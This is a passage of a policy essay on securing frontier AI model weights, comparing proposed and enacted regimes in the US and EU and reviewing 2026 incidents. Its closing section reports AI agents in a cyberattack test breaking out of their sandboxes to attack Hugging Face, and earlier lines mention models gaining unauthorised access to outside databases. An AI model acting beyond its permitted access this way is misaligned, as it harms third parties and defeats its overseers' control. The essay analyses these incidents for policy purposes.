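On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led standards body for frontier AI, a proposal close to industry certification. He would base it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis hoped to have the body running "before year-end". Testing would later become mandatory, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says nobody in the world knows what happens next*. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* highlights that the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became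 too dangerous. This power goes well beyond anything in RAND's certification scheme.

The idea quickly attracted support. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) named Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the heads of the technology companies Block and Box among its backers. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that, within three days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred something closer to SAFE-AI. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) describes his plan for a federal agency, modelled on the aviation regulator, with the power from its first day to block a release.

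Hassabis's plan to start with voluntary rules and make them mandatory later is roughly what happened in electricity, where the rules became mandatory only years later, after a huge blackout. FINRA is a stronger model than a voluntary body because US law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join it.

The proposal's main security weakness is timing. It centres on testing models shortly before release, but a thief could have taken the weights months earlier. The body would do more to prevent theft if it also certified how companies protect models during training and internal use.

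### Which developers should the rules cover?

SAFE-AI selects companies by the computation they use to train a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that this is the wrong trigger. Training computation was a reasonable proxy for danger while larger training runs were the main way to make better models. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which got better results by reasoning for longer before it answered. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month. Computation also gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually catches a larger number of ordinary models.

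It can also be unclear which computation to count. Suppose Fenwick trains its next model with 9 × 10^25 operations and uses another 2 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data. If the operations used to generate data count, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model belongs in SAFE-AI's top tier. If they don't, it belongs in the middle tier and Fenwick faces much lighter duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about failed training runs and about models that help to design their successors. A regulator could answer these questions, but companies would have a reason to arrange their training around the answers.

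Regulating uses of AI, such as in hiring or medicine, has other drawbacks. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that the cost of compliance would deter people from adopting AI. Rules on use also offer very little protection against theft, since thieves don't follow them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as companies rather than regulate individual models. For example, a law might apply to any company whose annual spending on AI research or computing exceeds a set amount. They count five to ten American companies at the frontier. Regulating companies suits security particularly well, because a company's networks, buildings and staff serve many models at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan also want regulators to examine practices that aren't tied to a single model, such as how a company handles secret research methods or watches for sabotage by insiders. A company-wide duty would also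 already apply during training, when nobody can be sure what the model will be able to do.

The main objection is that spending can also be a poor proxy for danger. If better methods kept halving the computation needed for a given level of performance every eight months, that level would take only an eighth as much computation after two years. A company could then build a model as dangerous as today's best for far less than the spending threshold. Distillation might make this cheaper still. Companies could also split their spending between subsidiaries and partners. Some large spenders, meanwhile, might never build a dangerous model.

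Brundage and many co-authors, including Ball and Ramakrishnan, define frontier AI by capability because capability relates more directly to risk. But a regulator can measure capability only once a model exists. For security, it seems best to use company spending as the main trigger and add a capability test to catch cheap but dangerous models. This is compatible with Ball and Ramakrishnan's position, since they want to de-emphasise rules about models without abolishing them.

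### What an audit can verify

A regulator also needs to know whether a company follows its security plan. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits by outside experts with access to confidential information. Unlike RAND's security levels, which describe how strong the protection is, AALs describe how confident an outsider can be in what the auditor reports.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could find | What they could miss | Rough cost |
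|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, with limited internal information | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Anything the company conceals | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Several months, with internal records and staff interviews | Sloppy practice and failures of basic security controls | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with access to all systems and decisions | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring or the hardware | Several million dollars a year |
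| AAL-4 | Continuous, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including quite small secret runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought that if significant investment began soon, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. Some evaluators have since started working inside frontier companies, which could give them the longer access that higher levels require.

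If Fenwick said it met SL4, an auditor at AAL-1 would largely accept the claim. At AAL-2, the auditor might discover from records and interviews that engineers routinely skipped the 24-hour wait before changing the code that protects the weights. SAFE-AI's inspections seem closest to AAL-2, with the addition of government break-in tests.

An audit can also be accurate but cover the wrong systems. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its public product well but leaves its training systems and stored weights much more exposed. Or an auditor might examine the flagship model and overlook a version that runs in a customer's data centre. To judge the risk of theft, the auditor has to find every copy of the weights. Even then, someone could carry out a copy on a USB stick and leave little trace.

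An AAL-2 audit assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. This is often reasonable when the audit covers protection against theft, because the company also wants to keep thieves out. It is much less reasonable when the audit is looking for secret misuse of the model by the company's own leaders, since they may control what the auditor sees.

### Cost, box-ticking, capture and ageing rules

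Audits cost little compared with training a frontier model. An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would have added a little over 1 percent to the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4. The security measures cost far more, and the burden is greatest for small companies. The security team that RAND asks for at SL3 would be 5 percent of the staff at a company with 2,000 employees, but because RAND sets a minimum of two dozen people, it would be 24 percent at a company with 100. Many defence suppliers with fewer than 50 employees already say that security rules make it hard to enter the market.

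Mitch and colleagues propose lighter duties for lower tiers, but this only partly solves the problem. Every covered developer, even in the bottom tier, would have to meet the prescriptive rules, which Mitch and colleagues suggest might match SL3. Taken literally, that could require a small start-up with a harmless model to hire two dozen security staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold would exempt such a start-up.

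Detailed rules also encourage box-ticking. A security expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations may complete the required steps and assume they are secure. The researchers think companies might take rules they wrote themselves more seriously, but government reviewers found that the electricity industry's own standards left out some recommended cybersecurity practices. Break-in tests seem a better remedy, because a tester who reaches the weights has found a real problem even if the company has completed every required step.

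Capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, is harder to prevent. Officials may depend on those companies for expertise, and the companies can hire them away at higher salaries. Brundage and colleagues point to the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. They also cite the accounting frauds at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their money from a few large clients.

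Frontier AI auditors would have few potential clients. In other fields, rules on auditors' independence often treat a client as too important once it provides 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for six frontier developers, and earned the same from each, would get nearly 17 percent of its fees from each one. Hassabis's proposed body would have a similar problem, because the companies it judged would pay for it. Brundage and colleagues want to find ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the companies being audited. They also propose a body to audit the auditors, with diverse funding and many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries.

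A government could misuse the regulator too. Under SAFE-AI, the President would choose the board of an institute that could halt a company's training, and might use the institute to punish a company he disliked. Senate confirmation offers some protection, and a quick appeal to the courts would add more. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision partly because that spreads power across several institutions.

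Rules can also become outdated before officials update them. Government reviewers found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical facilities in more than a decade. The usual solution is to put lasting goals in the law and let an expert body revise the detailed controls, but experts can also act too early and require a practice before anyone knows whether it works. Brundage and colleagues add that a certificate should lapse automatically when a company changes something important that the audit relied on.

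Congress also has to keep the law in force. The legal authority for the chemical security programme expired in 2023, so CISA, which ran it, could no longer enforce the rules.

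## What the laws of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require

Congress has not enacted SAFE-AI or anything like it. The main laws on how frontier developers protect their models come from California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, and none of them requires a company to reach one of RAND's security levels. The state laws require a company to describe its security measures and then carry them out. The EU's rules come closer to requiring a particular level, because a regulator can find a company's protection inadequate and order it to improve.

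| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, presumed to be those above 10^25 operations |
| Duty on weights | Describe security practices and follow them | Describe them in detail and follow them | Describe them and follow them | Protect weights adequately against attackers the company identifies |
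| Who checks | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new state office | Independent auditor, Attorney General and state emergency agency | European AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in January 2027, framework and audit in January 2028 | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |

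### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Its lighter duties apply to anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties and all the fines apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Fenwick, the invented company with $2 billion in revenue and a model of 3 × 10^26 operations, would be a large developer in all three states. The count of operations includes later fine-tuning, but the law doesn't mention computation used to generate artificial training data, so a company near the threshold could dispute whether it is covered.

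The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it approaches ten subjects. The seventh is cybersecurity to protect "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties."

Unlike RAND's study, that clause covers tampering with a model as well as theft. It also covers insiders, but a change that the chief executive has approved is presumably authorised, so the clause offers little protection against a company's own leaders. The law does not define "unreleased". The natural reading includes every model whose weights the company keeps to itself, even if customers use the model over the internet, but a company might argue that the word covers only models it has not yet launched.

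The clause lets the company choose which attackers to withstand and which measures to take. The description has legal force because the company must also "implement" and "comply with" its framework, and must not make materially false statements about doing so. The company can still weaken its promises, but if it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

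Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For Fenwick, that is 0.05 percent of annual revenue.

The incident reporting rules are weak on theft. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but theft of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury." If a foreign intelligence service copied Fenwick's model and quietly used it for research, Fenwick would not have to tell the state. The law's employment provisions use a broader definition that includes theft causing loss of property, but that definition only helps determine which employees get whistleblower protection.

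The framework exists to manage "catastrophic risk", but the definition of that term also leaves gaps. It requires a single incident to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal stole a model and closely supervised its attacks on hospitals, that oversight would arguably put the attacks outside the definition.

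The whistleblower rules may do more to expose poor security. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents can report to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they reasonably believe the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, even if the company is following its framework. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director a report accuses of wrongdoing. This exception is one of the few provisions in any of these laws that deal with possible misconduct by a company's leaders.

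### How New York and Illinois differ

New York originally passed a stronger version of its RAISE Act. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, which she signed into law the following March. Before those changes, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the act required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. "Reasonable" is a vague standard, but a court could have found that a company's security fell short of it, whatever the company had promised.

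The amendments replaced much of this text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). They also narrowed the definition of an incident. In an earlier version from the New York State Senate, theft of weights or unauthorised access to them counted as an incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), uses California's test of death or bodily injury.

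New York still goes somewhat further than California. From 1 January 2027, large developers must describe "in detail" how they handle security, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. They must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay the office's running costs. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, though that does not show who decides what its models do.

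A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without registering, which makes registration a little like a licence. But to register, the developer only has to file the required information and pay its share. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The office can write rules to implement the act and may consider requiring companies to report or publish more.

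The duties also apply only to frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that this excludes companies that only host or use other companies' models. A cloud company that stored a copy of Fenwick's weights would therefore have no duties of its own under the act, even though a thief could steal the model from its servers.

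Illinois followed in 2026 with a similar law. Its most distinctive feature, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), is a compulsory independent audit. California's bill would also have required audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded. At the same time, they raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

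The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to register from 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, they must also publish a framework, with the same clause on weights as in California, and hire an outside auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published.

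The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the section of the act that requires the framework. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. But the act gives the auditor no standard for judging whether the promised security is good enough. The company may redact the report to protect its cybersecurity before publishing it, and the state receives the same redacted version. Officials might therefore learn that Fenwick kept its promises without seeing the details of its security.

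The fines may be too low to deter companies from skipping the audit. The text the Illinois Senate passed sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, including failure to have an audit, and $3 million for later ones. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost at least $1 million, so skipping the first audit could cost a company no more than having it.

### The EU's security goal

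The EU AI Act puts special duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the European market. The act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Training Fenwick's model took 30 times the EU threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the safety and security rules assumed that these rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They warn that hundreds of models may soon pass the threshold, and want the Commission to update it.

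The act's detailed guidance is in a voluntary code of practice, but companies that don't sign the code must still comply with the act. A provider can follow the code or show in another way that it complies, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

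The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code commits signatories to "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for their models and physical infrastructure throughout a model's life. The protection must make the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release "acceptable". Signatories must achieve this result, and they follow three steps to work out what it requires.

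First, the company sets a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and the goal must take account of its models' current and expected capabilities. Second, the company implements measures to meet the goal, including those listed in the code's appendix. It may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and it may phase measures in as its models become more capable. Third, it explains the goal and the measures in a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. It must also explain how far the measures align with international standards or other guidance, and the code gives RAND's study as an example.

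Every goal must include two threats, non-state outsiders and insiders, which are close to the attackers that SL3 should stop. But the clause doesn't specify their budget or skill, so one company might prepare for a lone hacker and another for a crime syndicate. States are covered only as "other expected threat actors", so the company must first judge whether it expects them. It would be hard for a company with one of the world's best models to justify not expecting them. Even so, the reference to RAND's study only requires a company to explain how its measures compare, not to meet SL4.

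A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model. The exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief could download the better model instead. But it also means a company's duty to protect an ageing model can end when a competitor releases a stronger open-weight one.

The AI Office gets much more information than the American authorities do. It receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them, along with any independent security reviews that the company's confidentiality obligations allow it to share. It also normally gets an update at least every six months on the most capable models a company has on the market. But although the commitment to protect weights begins during development, the first report is due only when a model goes on the market, and the company can delay the full version by up to 15 business days. A company would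 not have to report on a model it kept for its own use.

### An honest but weak plan

Suppose Fenwick publishes a short, truthful security plan. Fenwick keeps its weights with a reputable cloud provider, requires a second login step and installs updates promptly. All 300 of its engineers can copy the weights, and nobody screens them. Fenwick states in the plan that it is protecting itself only against amateurs, roughly SL1. It then does exactly what the plan describes.

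California's Attorney General could do very little, and the state could not order Fenwick to secure the weights. Fenwick has published its framework, followed it and told the truth. The Attorney General might argue that such a thin document doesn't properly describe how Fenwick approaches security, but Fenwick could answer that by describing the same weak measures at greater length. If a worried engineer reported the danger, the law would protect the engineer from retaliation, and the state could pass the report to the governor or the federal government.

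If Fenwick had promised SL3 and delivered SL1, it could face a fine. The law therefore punishes a company that sets itself a high target and misses it more readily than one that sets a low target and meets it, so a cautious lawyer might well advise Fenwick to promise less.

In New York, the new office could use its rules to demand more detail, and embarrassment might persuade Fenwick to improve. It is less clear whether those rules could set a minimum level of security. The senator who introduced the amended RAISE Act has since introduced another bill to require minimum standards, which suggests he doesn't think the office can already impose them. In Illinois, from 2028, an auditor would probably find that Fenwick had substantially complied. Readers who saw only the audit summary might take that as a sign that Fenwick's weights were safe.

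The AI Office would have a much stronger case if Fenwick had signed the code and sold its model in Europe. A goal that covers only amateurs leaves out insiders, so it fails the code's own test. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents, obtain access to the model for evaluation and require the company to reduce the risk. It can also impose a fine, which for Fenwick could reach

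0.03 × $2 billion = $60 million.

That fine is 60 times California's maximum for one violation, and more than Fenwick's $40 million cap under SAFE-AI. Fenwick might still choose not to pay for the hypothetical $300 million security programme. The power to order changes, and ultimately to recall a model from the European market, therefore matters more than the fine.

A slightly better plan would be harder to challenge. Fenwick could add insiders and organised criminals to the attackers its security goal covers, claim that it doesn't expect a state to attack, and adopt most of the measures in the appendix. The AI Office would then have to show that this protection was inadequate. It might succeed, but without a fixed security level to cite, it would have to argue about how likely an attack is and how much the company should spend to prevent it.

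### What the first year has shown

There is still little evidence about SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the reasoning, and public bodies check their claims. In the year after the law passed, risks that had been hypothetical were documented, as models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

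Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but most of the practical questions they raise are still open. California has to decide how detailed frameworks should be, which companies the policies should cover and how to sort through incident reports. They think the state will also need more capacity for independent evaluation and better assurance that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. That last concern is consistent with the gap on theft. Their view that the checking is still incomplete is stronger evidence than their support for the general approach, because one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the state working group that first set out that approach and has since joined Anthropic.

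From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the state's Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. A low number of reported thefts would be weak evidence that thefts are rare, because the law doesn't require companies to report most of them.

In September 2026, California's governor issued an executive order on independent oversight. An executive order can direct state agencies, but raising the fines in SB 53 or adding a required level of security would take a new statute.

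Europe's rules are older, but their enforcement is at an earlier stage. The duties began in August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only engage with companies informally. It gained the power to compel them on 2 August 2026. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) notes that this was days after the first reported case of an AI agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation on its own.

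The European Commission has signalled that it will start gently, describing technical discussions with companies as "a first tool of choice". Most of the relevant providers have signed the code and are implementing it. Discussions may be the quickest way to fix an honest mistake, but they will work less well on a company that thinks better security is not worth the money, unless it believes the AI Office will eventually use its powers. The office also needs people who can judge a security plan. In 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the code wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, with better pay and faster hiring to attract them.

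### Is disclosure enough?

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. Such rules can become outdated, as the chemical security guidance did, but a company that only has to describe its security can adopt a better method as soon as one appears.

Disclosure also adds little burden, because it builds on what companies already do. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says the law makes companies' voluntary commitments binding so that companies compete on equal terms. Once several companies have published their practices, regulators can compare them and learn which are realistic. Writing the rules before then might lock in a mistake. This is a serious concern for anything like SL5, because RAND's experts disagreed about its most costly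 measures.

The argument against relying on disclosure is that the company still sets its own standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, wants agencies to have the power to set and enforce minimum safety measures. Companies spend too little on security because others bear part of the harm from a breach, and disclosure alone doesn't change that. Bad publicity might push a company to spend more, but only if outsiders can tell that its security is bad.

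Public disclosure works less well for security than for safety testing. Researchers can examine a published safety test and dispute the results, but a detailed description of a company's defences would help thieves. The state laws sensibly let companies redact such details. What remains may be too general for customers or investors to judge, so public pressure will be weakest where a company has the most to hide. Confidential reports to an expert regulator, as in the EU, avoid much of this problem.

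The argument about learning is also weaker for theft than for other risks, because regulators can't learn much from thefts that nobody has to report. Covert thefts by foreign states are the least likely to cause an injury that anyone can trace to the stolen model. Restoring New York's earlier definition of an incident would help by bringing in more reports. Some would be false alarms, but the added work would be small because there are only a handful of large developers.

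Requiring only disclosure makes most sense where experts don't yet know what good practice looks like. That is true of defence against the most capable states, but much less true of defence against criminals and insiders, for which NIST already has detailed standards. A better law would set minimum standards for defending against criminals and insiders, and require companies to disclose how they are preparing for attacks by the most capable states.

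The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026) would direct the state's AI office to set minimum standards for companies' frameworks, strict enough to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", and to review them every year. The standards would not be due until July 2028, and Congress may override state laws on frontier AI before then. Another state Senate proposal would bring in outside verifiers, whom developers could choose themselves until 2029.

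## Three security failures of 2026 and what they show about misuse

The laws and proposals described so far concentrate on preventing the theft of model weights. In the best-known security failures at American AI companies in 2026, outsiders used a restricted model without permission, Chinese companies copied models' abilities by asking them questions, and models under test broke into other organisations' computers. Nobody has reported that a frontier model's weights got out in any of these cases.

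This is only weak evidence that the weights are safe, because if a spy copied a 2026 model, the theft might not be discovered until the model was obsolete. But the three cases do show what can go wrong even when the weights aren't stolen.

### A contractor's access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it off general sale. In tests, the model had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser and had written working attacks, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

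Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that members of a private chat group got into the model on the same day. The article relied on one unnamed person and on documents Bloomberg's reporters had seen. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. One member reportedly worked for a contractor to Anthropic. The group used that person's access and made a good guess about where Anthropic would have put the model, drawing on information from an earlier breach at another company.

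Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that the access affected its core systems or went beyond that vendor. In that statement, it neither confirmed nor denied that the group had used the model.

It is unclear how large a role the contractor's employee played. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the employee led the effort and colleagues joined later, while The Next Web says only that the employee appears to have helped. The group reportedly acted out of curiosity and attacked nobody, but that seems to rest largely on its own account. David Lindner, a security executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, concluded that China must already have got in too. That is a guess, though it is reasonable to worry that a professional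 spy could have done what a few hobbyists did.

The group gained use of Mythos but did not get its weights. Losing the weights would have been more serious, because Anthropic could in principle read the group's requests and cut off its access, which it could never do with a stolen copy. But the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story two weeks later, and Mythos can write working attacks overnight for people with no security training.

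The contractor's employee and the vendor seem responsible, as does Anthropic for relying on the vendor's controls. A standard for protecting weights would probably not have helped. At SL3, RAND asks companies to screen people who have access to the weights, but this group needed only a way to send the model questions. Ordinary precautions, such as checking the identity of every user at every vendor and watching for unapproved accounts, would have done more.

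Even good precautions get harder to maintain as the list of users grows. Lindner thinks thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and says a leak "was bound to happen". Suppose 2,000 people had access and each had a one in a thousand chance of letting an outsider in. The chance that at least one of them would do so is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86, or 86 percent.

### Copying a model through its answers

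Distillation works by imitation. A developer sends the model it wants to copy, the teacher, a large number of prompts and saves the answers. It then adjusts the weights of its own model, the student, to make it more likely to give the same answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training on saved answers reduces this quantity, called the loss:

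loss = − Σ log p(teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far).

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the token the teacher wrote, and the sum covers every token in the saved answers. A token with p = 0.1 adds about 2.3 to the loss, which falls to about 0.1 if training raises p to 0.9.

This calculation doesn't involve the teacher's weights. The student has its own weights and can have a different size and architecture, so the owner can lock the teacher's weights away completely and still lose much of what makes the model valuable. Limits on outgoing data don't help much either, because text is compact. Ten billion tokens, at roughly four bytes each, take up 40 gigabytes, which RAND's suggested SL4 cap for a 2-terabyte model would let out in less than five months.

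A teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude, Anthropic's family of models, grade answers against written criteria. The developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is trained to do more of whatever scored well. The grades pass on some of the teacher's judgement in even less text.

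Distillation is a normal technique that developers often use to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over companies that distil a rival's model against the rival's terms of use. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity that month, according to Just Security.

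In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). The agencies name six companies and say they have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from American models since at least late 2024. The table combines the agencies' list with Anthropic's earlier counts.

| Company | Period | American models named | Abilities sought | Exchanges with Claude, as counted in February |
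|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Reasoning, legal tasks, writing | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Claude (including Fable 5), GPT, Gemini, Grok | Software engineering, mathematics | Over 3.4 million |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service | Not counted |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning, software engineering | Over 13 million |
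| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, several versions of GPT-5 | Coding, working as an agent | Not counted |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | Not specified | Not counted |

The companies that broke the terms of use, and the resellers who helped hide their identities, are the most obviously responsible. The agencies say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) rightly points out that this does not mean the government directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

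It is harder to say how much ability the companies gained. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, and say that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek extracted. But parts of their chronology are puzzling. They list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, although R1 came out early that year and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August. Later versions of R1 and V3 might explain some of this.

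The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it announced on 16 July 2026. Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three weeks in total by then, because the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw it for part of June. In *How distillation is used today*, the AI researcher natolambert writes that he thinks training on Fable 5's answers likely had no effect on K3. He also stresses that a developer still has much work to do after collecting another model's answers, including long rounds of filtering and reinforcement learning. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 suggested Chinese labs "might actually just be really good at developing models".

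Both sides may be partly right. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* treats training on a rival's outputs as a way for a trailing company to catch up but not, by itself, to overtake. Anthropic's figures are good evidence that companies tried to distil Claude on a large scale, and those companies probably expected it to help. The figures are weaker evidence of how much the resulting models depend on distillation. American developers also have an interest in attributing their rivals' success to copying, and Anthropic uses the campaigns to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported.

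A student model may not learn the teacher's refusals, because its developer chooses which of the teacher's answers to train it on. Anthropic expects illicitly distilled models to lack its safeguards.

No security level for weights would have stopped these campaigns. The agencies recommend that companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find with each other, and subtly worsen the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects to worsening answers because innocent customers would also be affected and have no way of knowing. Invented figures suggest that this problem is serious. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90 percent of the distillers but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The detector would flag 21,600 distillers and nearly 100,000 honest customers, so more than four in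 five of the people getting worse answers would be innocent. A company would need a much more accurate detector, or some further check, before it could fairly worsen answers in secret.

### Models under test that broke into other organisations

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had run the attack from start to finish and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models on its site, but it didn't know which model was behind the attack or who was running it. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own.

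OpenAI had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must exploit a flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The agents worked in sandboxes, computers meant to be sealed off from everything else, and OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that there were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved.

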